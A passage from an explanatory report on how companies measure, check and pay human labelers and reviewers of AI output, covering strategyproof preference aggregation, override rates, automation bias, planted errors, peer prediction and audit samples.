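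Ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's labels without tracking who gave them, comes close to this. Under the paper's assumptions, the trained model behaves on average as though it picked a labeler at random for each question and copied that person's choice. In the example it would include the warning 58 per cent of the time, and the tenth labeler could lower that to 54 per cent by exaggerating. If people always chose the side they preferred, however slightly, the warning would appear 90 per cent of the time and he could do no better than report honestly. The protection against exaggeration becomes complete only as the randomness in people's choices disappears. It also assumes that the model answers in proportion to its scores, whereas a heavily optimised model would include the warning almost always instead of 58 per cent of the time.

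Like the median, counting directions can let a large majority with a faint preference defeat a few people with a very strong one. In the worst case, Wojtowicz and colleagues find no limit to the share of the possible benefit that copying a random person can lose. They then tried the rules on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car accidents, and language model answers. The loss was limited in all four because the lopsided pattern behind the worst case did not arise. Some of the 2,387 people in the language model data still ended up worse off than if the system had chosen at random.

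In most paid labeling, deliberate misreporting is probably a smaller problem than rushed work. Workers paid by the task have little reason to spend effort steering a model, and one person among hundreds can shift it only slightly when the company pools their labels. The theory applies better to small panels of experts, or to projects that ask for the views of groups with a stake in the outcome.

Both papers also define protection against one person acting alone, with everyone else's labels unchanged. A strategyproof rule can't correct a mistake that most labelers make honestly. If six labelers in ten are short of time and choose the longer answer, the median and the vote count will both be biased towards length.

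## Measuring the people who review a system's output

Reviewers approve or override the tax assistant's answers before customers receive them. Their managers can count approvals and overrides, measure how often reviewers agree with the system, and time each review. If reviewers can only approve or override, a 2 per cent override rate, a 98 per cent approval rate and 98 per cent agreement with the system are the same measurement. Managers like a low override rate because it suggests that the system works, but the rate also falls when reviewers stop looking for errors.

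Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the reviewer catches, and w the share of correct answers that she overrides by mistake. The override rate is

O = ec + (1 − e)w

and the share of all answers that are wrong and get past her is e(1 − c). The company sees only O. In the table, w is 1 per cent and each reviewer handles 10,000 answers.

| | System 99% right, reviewer catches 80% of errors | System 95% right, reviewer catches 17% of errors |
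|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 500 |
| Wrong answers she overrides | 80 | 85 |
| Correct answers she overrides | 99 | 95 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Wrong answers that reach customers | 20 (0.2%) | 415 (4.2%) |

Customers of the weaker system receive about 20 times as many wrong answers, although the override rate is the same. Tracking the rate over time doesn't help either. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the errors of a system that is 95 per cent right, she overrides about 5 per cent of its answers. The rate falls to 1.8 per cent if engineers make the system 99 per cent right, but it can fall just as far if the system doesn't change and she starts missing most of the errors.

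A manager who examined only the overrides would learn little more, since 45 per cent of them are justified in one case and 47 per cent in the other. Somebody has to reread answers the reviewer approved. A random sample of 100 approved answers would contain at least one error 99 per cent of the time with the weaker system and 18 per cent of the time with the better one.

### When agreement becomes the target

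If a company tells reviewers to keep overrides below 1 per cent while the system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer who meets the target must approve wrong answers in more than 4 per cent of cases, even without ever overriding a correct one. A speed target has a similar effect. Approving an answer can take one click, while overriding it requires careful reading and often writing a corrected version, so a reviewer who has fallen behind can catch up by approving.

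NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, set a target of this kind. Its algorithm predicted how many days patients would need in nursing-home rehabilitation. Ars Technica, summarising documents obtained by the health news site STAT, reports that NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, and narrowed the margin to 1 per cent in 2023. Those who missed the target faced discipline or dismissal. STAT's *Denied by AI* describes it as an overall target. For a case manager with 30 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, 1 per cent is six days in total, so one patient who needs an extra week exceeds the allowance.

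Some employees argued that patients needed more time, but the Association of Health Care Journalists (2024) notes in *STAT's Denied by AI series a model of solid investigative journalism* that the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. UnitedHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. The Hospitalist quotes a NaviHealth spokesperson as saying that the company did not use the algorithm to decide coverage and that a lawsuit over it had no merit. But it is hard to call a prediction merely a guide when staff can lose their jobs for departing from it. Under that rule, close agreement between staff and the algorithm was no evidence that the predictions were good.

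Content moderators have worked to an agreement target, although they judged users' posts rather than a machine's output. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees at a Phoenix site that the contractor Cognizant ran for Facebook. Facebook wanted 95 per cent "accuracy", meaning the share of a moderator's decisions that auditors agreed with. One moderator made about 1,500 decisions a week, spending less than 30 seconds on each, and Facebook picked 50 or 60 at random for audit. He called the accuracy number "fake", pointing out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision counted as correct.

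Random selection helped, because moderators couldn't tell which decisions would count. But the sample was small for a score that could get somebody fired. Three disagreements in a week's 55 audited posts put a moderator below 95 per cent, and this would happen nearly one week in four to a moderator who agreed with the auditors 97 per cent of the time. Moderators therefore had good reason to appeal, and two former auditors told Newton that moderators regularly broke the rules by lobbying them in person. One auditor said that moderators had confronted him in the car park and threatened to beat him. An auditor who gives in raises the score without improving moderation. Auditors did not give in often enough for the site to reach its target, since its accuracy usually stayed in the high 80s or low 90s. A Facebook spokeswoman said the stories did not reflect the daily experience of most of its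 contractors.

### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

Reviewers can defer to a system even if nobody sets a target. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly.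 The right suggestions may have helped, so the higher figures do not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. It would also be unusual for a product to start perfectly and then err in 30 per cent of cases.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases both with and without a model's help, so deference can be separated from ordinary mistakes. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. This count overstates deference, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without help. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed a right diagnosis to match the model's wrong one. With the model's help, 477 diagnoses went from wrong to right and 32 went from right to wrong.

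The trial is encouraging for a model that is right 98 per cent of the time, but less reassuring about the pathologists' independence. Without help, they had been right in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so they switched to the model's wrong answer in at least three in ten of the cases they had got right.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested pathologists who estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. Of 560 assisted estimates, 38 (about 7 per cent) moved from the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice, and 29 moved from the wrong side to the correct side after right advice. These counts are small and descriptive. Time pressure did not change how often pathologists followed wrong advice, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a company that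 counted only how often reviewers changed their minds would miss the harm done by a short time limit.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. A manager who thinks that reviewers override too much may therefore be right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. It suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to check the advice properly. Reviewers whose managers count only cleared items may also lack that incentive, which hospital consultants usually have.

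### Labels that start as a machine's suggestion

Labelers face the same pull when a company asks them to correct labels that a model has already filled in. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 labelers. In the main part, five people read each of 200 quotes from community discussions about Covid-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied. Some labelers worked alone and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose.

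| Labelers who chose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions. All five labelers agreed with GPT-4 most often when its labels were highlighted in advance.

The researchers then used the labels to grade GPT-4 with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. The theme of basing vaccine decisions on data applied to 4 quotes in the unassisted labels and 19 in the assisted ones. Labelers with suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster.

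Some of the suggestions may have improved the labels, because these themes have no settled answer and people working alone often disagreed. Agreement among the five labelers can't show whether the labels improved, because all five started from the same suggestion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bias in the Loop* that studies praising pre-filled labels have often measured quality by agreement.

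Their own experiment used a task with right answers. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports, and planted errors in some of them so that they could count both undercorrection (accepting a wrong figure) and overcorrection (rejecting a right one). Half of the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures than the others, which looks like a way of avoiding work. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy was no lower (68 per cent, against 66 for the others).

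A manager would have learned little about these reviewers from their time per item. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, and total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. However, longer work was associated with better accuracy in a statistical model that controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other factors, so the evidence on time is mixed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers with a low opinion of AI caught more errors.

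*WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a simple remedy in which the labeler sees the model's label only after recording her own. The first labels stay independent, so agreement between them is still informative, and the model's label can still reveal what people overlooked. However, the labeler has to do the full task first, and companies usually pre-fill labels to avoid paying for that.

### Twice as many changes, and less comment on them

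Programmers propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

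Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The rise includes company-wide trends, and the main estimate of the gain from using AI is lower, at 1.46 times. The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Unlike the leaderboards that rewarded token use, this target coincided with an increase in the work it was meant to measure.

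The burden fell on reviewers, whose work the target did not measure. The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
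| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. A missing comment does not prove that a review was careless, since a good change may need none. But reviewers with twice the load seem unlikely to have read everything as closely as before.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat. Reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. The merge rate is poor evidence of quality because it depends on how strict the reviewers are, and it would be high if they approved everything. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review, but somebody has to notice the fault first.

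Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes contain a fault. If reviewers catch 5 of these and developers later revert 1 of the 5 that got through, 4 faulty changes stay in the product. If reviewers catch only 2, and developers revert 1 of the 8 that got through because they know the code less well, the number of reverts is the same but 7 faulty changes stay in the product.

The study does not show that this happened. Flat revert rates make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, because developers would probably have noticed some of the damage. He and colleagues claim no more than that, and they acknowledge that the rates miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6 times per developer, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new.

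They recommend setting targets for how much code people review, and how thoroughly, alongside the output target. A coverage target would have exposed the fall from 89 to 68 per cent. Thoroughness is harder to measure, since a reviewer with a quota of comments can meet it by writing "looks good" on everything.

Elsewhere, reviewers also comment less, but the reasons are unclear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code from 224 organisations and found that human comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull request. People reviewed AI-assisted ones less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. So the gap may depend more on who uses AI than on how reviewers treat AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, 79 per cent of merged pull requests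 that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

### Planting known errors

A company can measure what share of errors a reviewer catches by planting known errors in her queue, much as it tests labelers with gold questions. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish her from a colleague who catches 17 per cent, but not from one who catches 75 per cent.

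Planted errors also make the override rate useful. If the company adds answers that it knows to be correct, it can estimate w as well as c, and then work out how often the system is wrong:

e = (O − w)/(c − w)

If a reviewer overrides 1.8 per cent of the system's outputs, and w, the share of correct outputs she overrides, is 1 per cent, the system's error rate depends on how many errors she catches. If she catches 80 per cent of them, the system is wrong about 1 per cent of the time. If she catches 17 per cent, it is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. These estimates are sensitive to w. If w were 1.5 per cent, the first estimate would fall to about 0.4 per cent, so the company would need a large number of known correct answers to rely on the estimates.

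The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82 per cent of misspelt figures but 31 per cent of errors that they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. This fits research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which people deferred to a system more as its output became harder to check. Suppose a company plants only misspelt figures, but four in five of its system's real errors break a rule and the rest are misspelt figures. At the rates in the experiment, it would measure a catch rate of 82 per cent when the true rate was about 41 per cent. The company could reuse real errors, but it knows only about those that somebody caught, which are probably easier to spot.

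Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, especially if they all share one engineer's style or the company reuses them. Planted errors can also change how reviewers work. If a system is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the company plants errors in another 2 per cent of the queue, two thirds of the errors a reviewer meets are tests. She will expect errors more often and may read more carefully. That is useful while the tests last, but her score would overstate how well she reads without them. If the company rewards only a high catch rate, she can reach 100 per cent by overriding everything, so it also has to score her on outputs known to be correct.

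The company must make sure that planted errors never reach customers, even when a reviewer approves them. The safest way is to plant them in answers to old questions that nobody is waiting on, though reviewers may spot these if live questions look different. If the company alters an answer to a live question, its software has to block the altered version whatever the reviewer decides, and somebody still has to review the original. The company must also remove planted items from its records, because it may train the next model on reviewers' decisions, and an approved error would then become a label. In code review, a planted fault that a reviewer approves could enter the product, and other developers might build on it before anyone removes it.

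## Paying and checking labelers so that careful work pays

Planted errors show how carefully a reviewer or labeler works but give her no reason to work more carefully. A labeler paid by the task loses money by slowing down, so a company that wants careful work has to make failing a check cost her more than she gains by rushing.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose that careful work costs a labeler c more per item than careless work, mostly in time. The company checks each item with probability p. A careful answer passes a check with probability h, a careless one passes with probability g, and a labeler who fails loses L. Carelessness raises her chance of failing by p(h − g), so care pays when

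p(h − g)L ≥ c

If a labeler earns $15 an hour and needs 72 extra seconds to read an item properly, the cost of care, c, is $0.30 per item. If the company checks 5 per cent of items, and careful answers pass 95 per cent of checks while guesses pass half, the penalty for failing a check, L, must be at least $13.33 to make careful work worthwhile. That is the pay for nearly eleven tasks at $1.25 each. A careful labeler will also lose this amount about once in 400 items, because 5 per cent of her items are checked and she fails one check in 20.

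| Change to the example | Smallest penalty that makes care pay |
|---|---|
| None | $13.33 |
| The company checks 1% of items | $66.67 |
| Hourly pay reduces c to $0.05 | $2.22 |
| The items are close calls, and careful answers pass only 60% of checks | $60 |
| Labelers recognise 80% of the checks | $64 |

Hourly pay helps because labelers no longer lose earnings by spending the extra 72 seconds, so c includes only their effort. Paying by the task gives labelers a reason to rush, and a company that then adds heavy penalties for rushing is spending money to counteract its own pay rule.

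The last row shows why the attacks on gold sets matter so much. When labelers recognise four checks in five, an item that looks ordinary has only a 1 per cent chance of being a check. If they recognise every check and take care only on those, the checks never catch careless work on the other items, so no penalty is large enough to deter it.

If the checks are drawn at random from finished work, labelers can't recognise them while working. Manheim lists randomisation as a defence against gaming, along with secrecy and choosing the metric afterwards, but warns that secrecy can damage trust and make a scheme seem unfair. A random draw needs no secrecy, so the company can tell everyone exactly how it works. However, someone competent has to redo each item drawn, whereas a gold question already has an answer.

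### Checking people who are allowed to disagree

Careful people often disagree about which of two answers is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to monitor and pay preference labelers. In its model, a labeler gives a share η (eta) of items her full attention and picks at random on the rest. On the items she attends to, she chooses as a randomly drawn member of the population would, so if three-quarters of people prefer one answer, she picks it 75 per cent of the time.

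Suppose an expert relabels some of her items and also picks the popular answer 75 per cent of the time. The two agree with probability

(1 + kη)/2

where k measures how clear the choices are to both of them. Here k is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.25. A labeler who attends to everything agrees with the expert on 62.5 per cent of items, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of them agrees on 60 per cent. Telling these two people apart, with a 5 per cent risk of error in each direction, would take about 4,100 checks.

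A better test could use fewer checks. Liu and colleagues calculated a limit that no test can beat, even one that knows how the population splits on every pair, and applied it to four public preference datasets. On three of them, the best possible test needed 100 to 500 checks per labeler to bring its errors down to a reasonable level. A labeler might produce 1,000 labels a week, and the researchers point out that a company that could afford to have experts check hundreds of those labels could hire the experts to do the labeling.

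Their alternative is to show the labeler some pairs twice and count how often she gives the same answer. In their simulations, an attentive labeler agrees with herself on 99 per cent of repeated pairs, while one who flips a coin on a fifth of items does so on about 89 per cent. Around 60 repeated pairs are enough to tell them apart, with no expert involved.

Like any repeat labeling, the method misses consistent shortcuts, which the coin-flip model leaves out. Paying for consistency would reward those shortcuts. Someone who always picks the answer on the left would also pass, unless the company swaps the two answers the second time. The method is good at finding people who click at random, but it should not be used to judge whether the labels are right.

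### A bonus or a sliding scale

Liu and colleagues then ask how to base pay on these noisy checks. The labeler chooses η by weighing the money against the effort. She dislikes risk, so the company has to pay her extra when her pay depends partly on luck. The researchers compare the company's profit with what it would earn if it could see η directly.

A common scheme pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a test on n checked items. Its shortfall from the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). If pay instead rises in step with the share of checks passed, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which is provably the fastest rate any scheme can achieve. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its size when pay rises with the share passed, and to about 44 per cent under the fixed bonus.

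The bonus does worse because the labeler adjusts her effort to it. Extra care improves her chance of a bonus mainly when she is close to the pass mark. As the test becomes more precise, a labeler comfortably above the mark is almost certain to pass, so she can ease off until she is only a little above it. This offsets part of the gain from better testing.

The informativeness of each check matters too. The shortfall under the sliding scale is inversely proportional to n times

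I = k²/(1 − k²η²)

With η at 0.9, I is about 0.066 for the expert in the example and 4.3 for a repeated pair, so one repeat can replace about 66 expert checks. These mathematical results, illustrated with simulations, assume the coin-flip model and a labeler who knows how the company monitors her and calculates her best response. The advice to prefer a sliding scale seems likely to hold outside the model, since a sliding scale also keeps a careful labeler from losing a whole bonus over one unlucky check.

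### Letting a reward model pick the gold questions

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, a companion to *How Humans Help LLMs* from an overlapping team, proves that the slow rate for pass-or-fail bonuses holds for a much wider family of tests. It then addresses a practical problem, which is that gold questions need answers known with certainty and preference data has few of these.

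The researchers used a reward model to choose the pairs. For each pair, the model predicts the chance that people would prefer one answer to the other, and the company keeps the pairs with chances closest to 0 or 1. On most of the six public datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded choices for more than 90 per cent of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

They tested such questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person picked the safer answer in each of nine pairs and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay for getting the two gold questions right. Half of the participants had gold questions that looked like the others. The other half saw the same two questions with an added line telling them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. The table gives accuracy on the seven ordinary pairs.

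| Type of gold question | People who got both right | People who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds identified better labelers, and the ordinary-looking kind worked slightly better. With 45 people in each group and seven ordinary pairs per person, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether it made anyone more careful.

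Selecting by certainty also tends to pick the easiest pairs, which a labeler may get right at a glance while guessing on the close calls. If the reward model overrates long answers, some of its gold answers will be the long ones, and the company will end up paying labelers to make the same mistake. The researchers suggest that experts filter the model's selection, which should remove the worst cases.

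### Paying for agreement that habit does not explain

Gold questions leave most of the work unchecked, so a payment rule that covers every item and doesn't require known answers would be useful. Paying labelers for agreeing with each other fails, because they can agree perfectly by marking every item as sound without reading it.

Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that use other labelers' answers more cleverly. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed one for yes-or-no tasks. It pays two labelers for agreeing on an item and then subtracts the agreement that their general habits would produce. If the first labeler flags a share f₁ of her other items and the second flags a share f₂ of his, each earns

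(1 if they agree on this item, otherwise 0) − [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

The company estimates the two shares from items that only one of the pair has labeled. Two labelers who mark everything as sound always agree, but their expected agreement rate is also 1, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Two labelers who flip coins agree half the time, which is also their expected rate, so they earn nothing on average.

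Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort with honest answers is an equilibrium (nobody gains by being the only one to change) and that no other equilibrium pays labelers more. If each item has any chance of also going to a trusted labeler, careful work becomes essentially the only equilibrium, even when the company does not know who the trusted labelers are. The aim here is to get a labeler to form a view in the first place, whereas the strategyproof training methods protect against one who misreports a view she already holds.

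In the kappa example, this rule would pay the careful pair of labelers less than the pair who flag every answer without bullet points. Its average payment is the numerator of kappa, which is observed agreement minus the agreement expected from how often each labeler flags answers. The careful pair agree on 78.1 per cent of answers, against an expected 64.6 per cent, and would earn about 0.135 per item. The other pair always agree, against the same expected 64.6 per cent, and would earn about 0.354.

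So two labelers who both use the shortcut earn more than two and a half times as much as two careful ones, for less work. If the company pays $2.22 per point, which just covers the 30 cents an item that careful work costs a labeler, those using the shortcut each collect 79 cents an item. A careful labeler whose partner uses the shortcut does worse still. Bullet points are unrelated to faults in this example, so the two agree only as often as chance predicts, and both earn nothing. Once more than about 28 per cent of labelers use the shortcut, it pays better than careful work even before counting the time saved.

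This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that a labeler who makes no effort can do no better than guess. Under that assumption, only the true answer could make two people's labels match item by item. But labelers can also match by relying on features visible at a glance, such as layout or length.

### A few true checks instead

Students who grade one another's essays face the same temptation, since they can judge an essay by its length and grammatical errors instead of reading it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) models this shortcut. It proves that none of the usual payment rules, which use only the graders' reports and require no advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, can guarantee that careful, honest grading is the best-paid equilibrium. Such rules cannot distinguish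 agreement about quality from agreement about length.

Gao and colleagues cite three peer prediction experiments in which people mostly reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

Their own proposal is simpler. Trusted people, such as teaching assistants, grade a small random share of the essays. A student earns credit for agreeing with the trusted grade on any of these essays she also graded, and a fixed amount for the rest. Her reward no longer depends on the other students, so if the stakes are high enough, careful grading is her best choice whatever they do. The researchers had already used a similar system for three years in a large class and report that it worked well.

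They also considered a hybrid that uses trusted grades for some essays and peer prediction for the rest. They prove that, for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that fitted their setting, the hybrid needs more trusted grades than using trusted grades alone, even though it draws on more information.

The labeling example shows why. With fixed pay for unchecked items, the checks have to outweigh only the 30 cents that rushing saves. If the company adds peer prediction on the unchecked items and everybody else uses the bullet-point shortcut, a labeler who switches to careful work also gives up 79 cents on each of those items. A penalty that was just large enough when the company checked 5 per cent of items would then be enough only if it checked about 16 per cent.

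Dasgupta and Ghosh dismissed random checking as very wasteful at the scale needed to create the right incentives. They are right if the labeler risks only her pay for the item checked. With $1.25 at stake, the company in the example would have to check 53 per cent of the work. Gao and colleagues have the better argument when a labeler who fails checks can lose more than that, such as a bonus or future work. Their result depends on the trusted graders being unbiased. If teaching assistants serving as trusted graders also graded by length, the whole class would learn to do the same.

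### Showing labelers the answers

Labelers can also learn from a check if the company shows them the correct answer afterwards, as Appen normally does when they get one wrong. Researchers call this visible gold, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* compares it with other standard ways of improving quality.

Researchers, most of them at Amazon, asked people on Mechanical Turk to draw a box around every face in photographs containing between 1 and 14 faces. They scored each photograph from 0 to 100 by how closely the boxes overlapped the correct ones, counting each missed face as 0. In the baseline, labelers earned 16 cents for a photograph with up to seven faces and 44 cents for one with more, so they earned the same for one face as for seven. Quality fell steadily as the number of faces rose.

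| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 73.7 |
| Visible gold | 75.5 |
| Splitting each photograph into jobs of up to three faces (two versions) | 71.7 and 67.5 |
| Pay proportional to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| 4 cents in advance, the rest as a bonus for correct boxes | 59.5 |
| Several labelers adding to the same photograph in turn | 55.6 |

Visible gold was the only method that improved on the baseline. The bonus for each correct box is close to what economic theory recommends, but it did badly. The researchers think people were unwilling to work hard on a task advertised at 4 cents with no guarantee of the rest. An incentive of any size has no effect on the inequality if labelers do not believe in it.

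Basic visible gold improved results by less than two points. A refined version, which gave labelers more gold questions at the start and fewer later, showed them a running accuracy score, paid bonuses at different levels, and removed people who kept failing, reached 79.3. In a separate comparison, a bonus worth half the normal pay did no better than a warning that people who did poor work would lose future tasks (74.7 against 75.5, a difference that chance could explain).

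These experiments combined feedback with consequences, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Some of the improvement may also come from selection, since an average can rise when weaker workers leave, as at Safelite. Many people left after a few tasks once they encountered the checks, which the researchers regard as an advantage. The researchers drew all participants from a pool that had already qualified for this type of task, and only 24 people worked in the baseline.

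### Higher pay and clearer instructions

Early research on crowdwork found that higher pay did not improve quality. The Amazon study's review of that literature suggests that the pay differences may have been too small, or that workers may have based their idea of a fair wage on the pay they were offered. Later studies chose tasks in which extra time produces better answers, and found that quality rose with pay.

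Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, compared pay with instructions in a single experiment. They asked 307 people to judge from 100 photographs of building entrances whether a wheelchair user would find each one free of barriers. One group got a vague standard, that the entrance must be accessible without another person's help. A second group got detailed rules, for example that a doorstep can be up to two centimetres high and a ramp must have a handrail. A third got an incomplete version of the rules. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus, in addition to their base pay of £4.50, if at least 8 of 10 answers drawn at random after they finished were correct.

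| | Accuracy | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 seconds |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 seconds |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 seconds |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 seconds |

People with both the rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7 per cent. Incomplete rules helped very little (76.8 per cent), so the rules' benefit came from their details.

The bonus made people work 27 per cent longer for about two more correct answers in a hundred. The gain may have been small partly because the bonus rewarded improvement so weakly. A person who raises her accuracy from 78.2 to 80.1 per cent raises her chance of getting at least 8 out of 10 from about 62 to 68 per cent, which adds 17 pence to her expected pay. The company pays the £3 bonus to roughly two people in three, so each extra correct answer costs it about £1. If it instead raised base pay by 15 per cent to cover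 the extra time that rules take, each extra correct answer from the rules would cost about 6 pence, not counting the cost of writing them.

The advantage of rules is partly built into the experiment, because one of the researchers decided the correct answers by applying the detailed rules. Anyone who judged a ramp without a handrail to be usable was counted as wrong, and only people who had read the rules could know that a handrail was required. This doesn't matter if the company wants labels that follow a building code, but the experiment can't show that rules make labels more accurate about whether wheelchair users can actually get in.

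A detailed rule that is wrong also leads labelers to make the same mistake, as Meta's guidelines may have done with refusals. Laux and colleagues still make a good case for spending money on instructions before bonuses. People given rules also found the work easier, reporting trouble with 14 photographs on average, compared with 18 for people given the vague standard.

### An audit that affects nobody's pay

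Every scheme so far ties money to a measurement, which gives people a reason to influence it. Managers rate staff more generously when pay depends on the rating, and garment workers report more harassment when nobody can trace the report to them. A company that pays labelers by a score can therefore keep a second measurement that has no consequences for anyone, and check whether the two rise and fall together.

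The company builds this audit sample by drawing ordinary items at random after the labelers have finished. A competent auditor slowly relabels each item without seeing the original label, since people tend to defer to an answer already on the screen. The auditor also does not learn who labeled the item. Suppose the company audits 400 items each quarter and gets these results.

| Quarter | Average score that counts for pay | Accuracy in the audit |
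|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 88% |
| 2 | 93% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% |

The gap between the columns means little, because gold questions may be easier than ordinary work, but their trends matter. With 400 items, two audits can differ by about five points by chance, so the fall in the third quarter might be chance. The eight-point fall by the fourth quarter is very unlikely to be, and it happened while the paid score was at its highest. Labelers may have learned the gold questions, or a tighter time limit may have pushed them all towards the same shortcut.

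Random checks that affect pay are still useful as an incentive, and they may draw items the same way as the separate sample. The separate sample is needed because results that affect pay can be changed afterwards. A labeler who loses money over a check has reason to contest it, and an auditor who meets her every day has reason to give way, as some did at the Phoenix moderation site. The manager must have nothing at stake in the separate sample either. If the head of labeling earns a bonus for a good audit, or a contractor keeps its contract because of one, somebody will find a way to raise the audit score without improving the labels.

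An audit that never changes anything is a waste of money. The company can respond to a bad result by rewriting instructions, lengthening time limits or replacing the gold set, but cutting the labelers' pay would turn the audit into another target. The company can also have the auditor redo some items from earlier quarters each time. If those scores change, the auditor's standard has moved, and the trend in the table is unreliable.

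Manheim counts speed among the qualities of a good metric, since people learn faster from immediate feedback. An audit is slow and gives labelers no feedback, which would be a serious fault in an incentive but does little harm when the audit is only meant to check an incentive. Manheim also recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could exploit a metric before introducing it. A manager who spent ten minutes asking how labelers could earn the most money under the peer-prediction rule without reading would probably think of something like the bullet-point shortcut.

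### What each method costs

The table assumes that a label costs $1.25 and takes five minutes, and that an expert costs $60 an hour.

| Method | Added cost per ordinary label | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert redoes 5% of items at the labeler's pace | $0.25 | Errors the expert shares |
| Visible gold on one task in five | $0.31, plus writing the questions | Carelessness on ordinary items, once labelers can spot the gold |
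| Visible gold that thins out to 11% of tasks | $0.15, plus writing the questions | The same |
| Labeler repeats 5% of items | $0.06 | Any rule she applies consistently |
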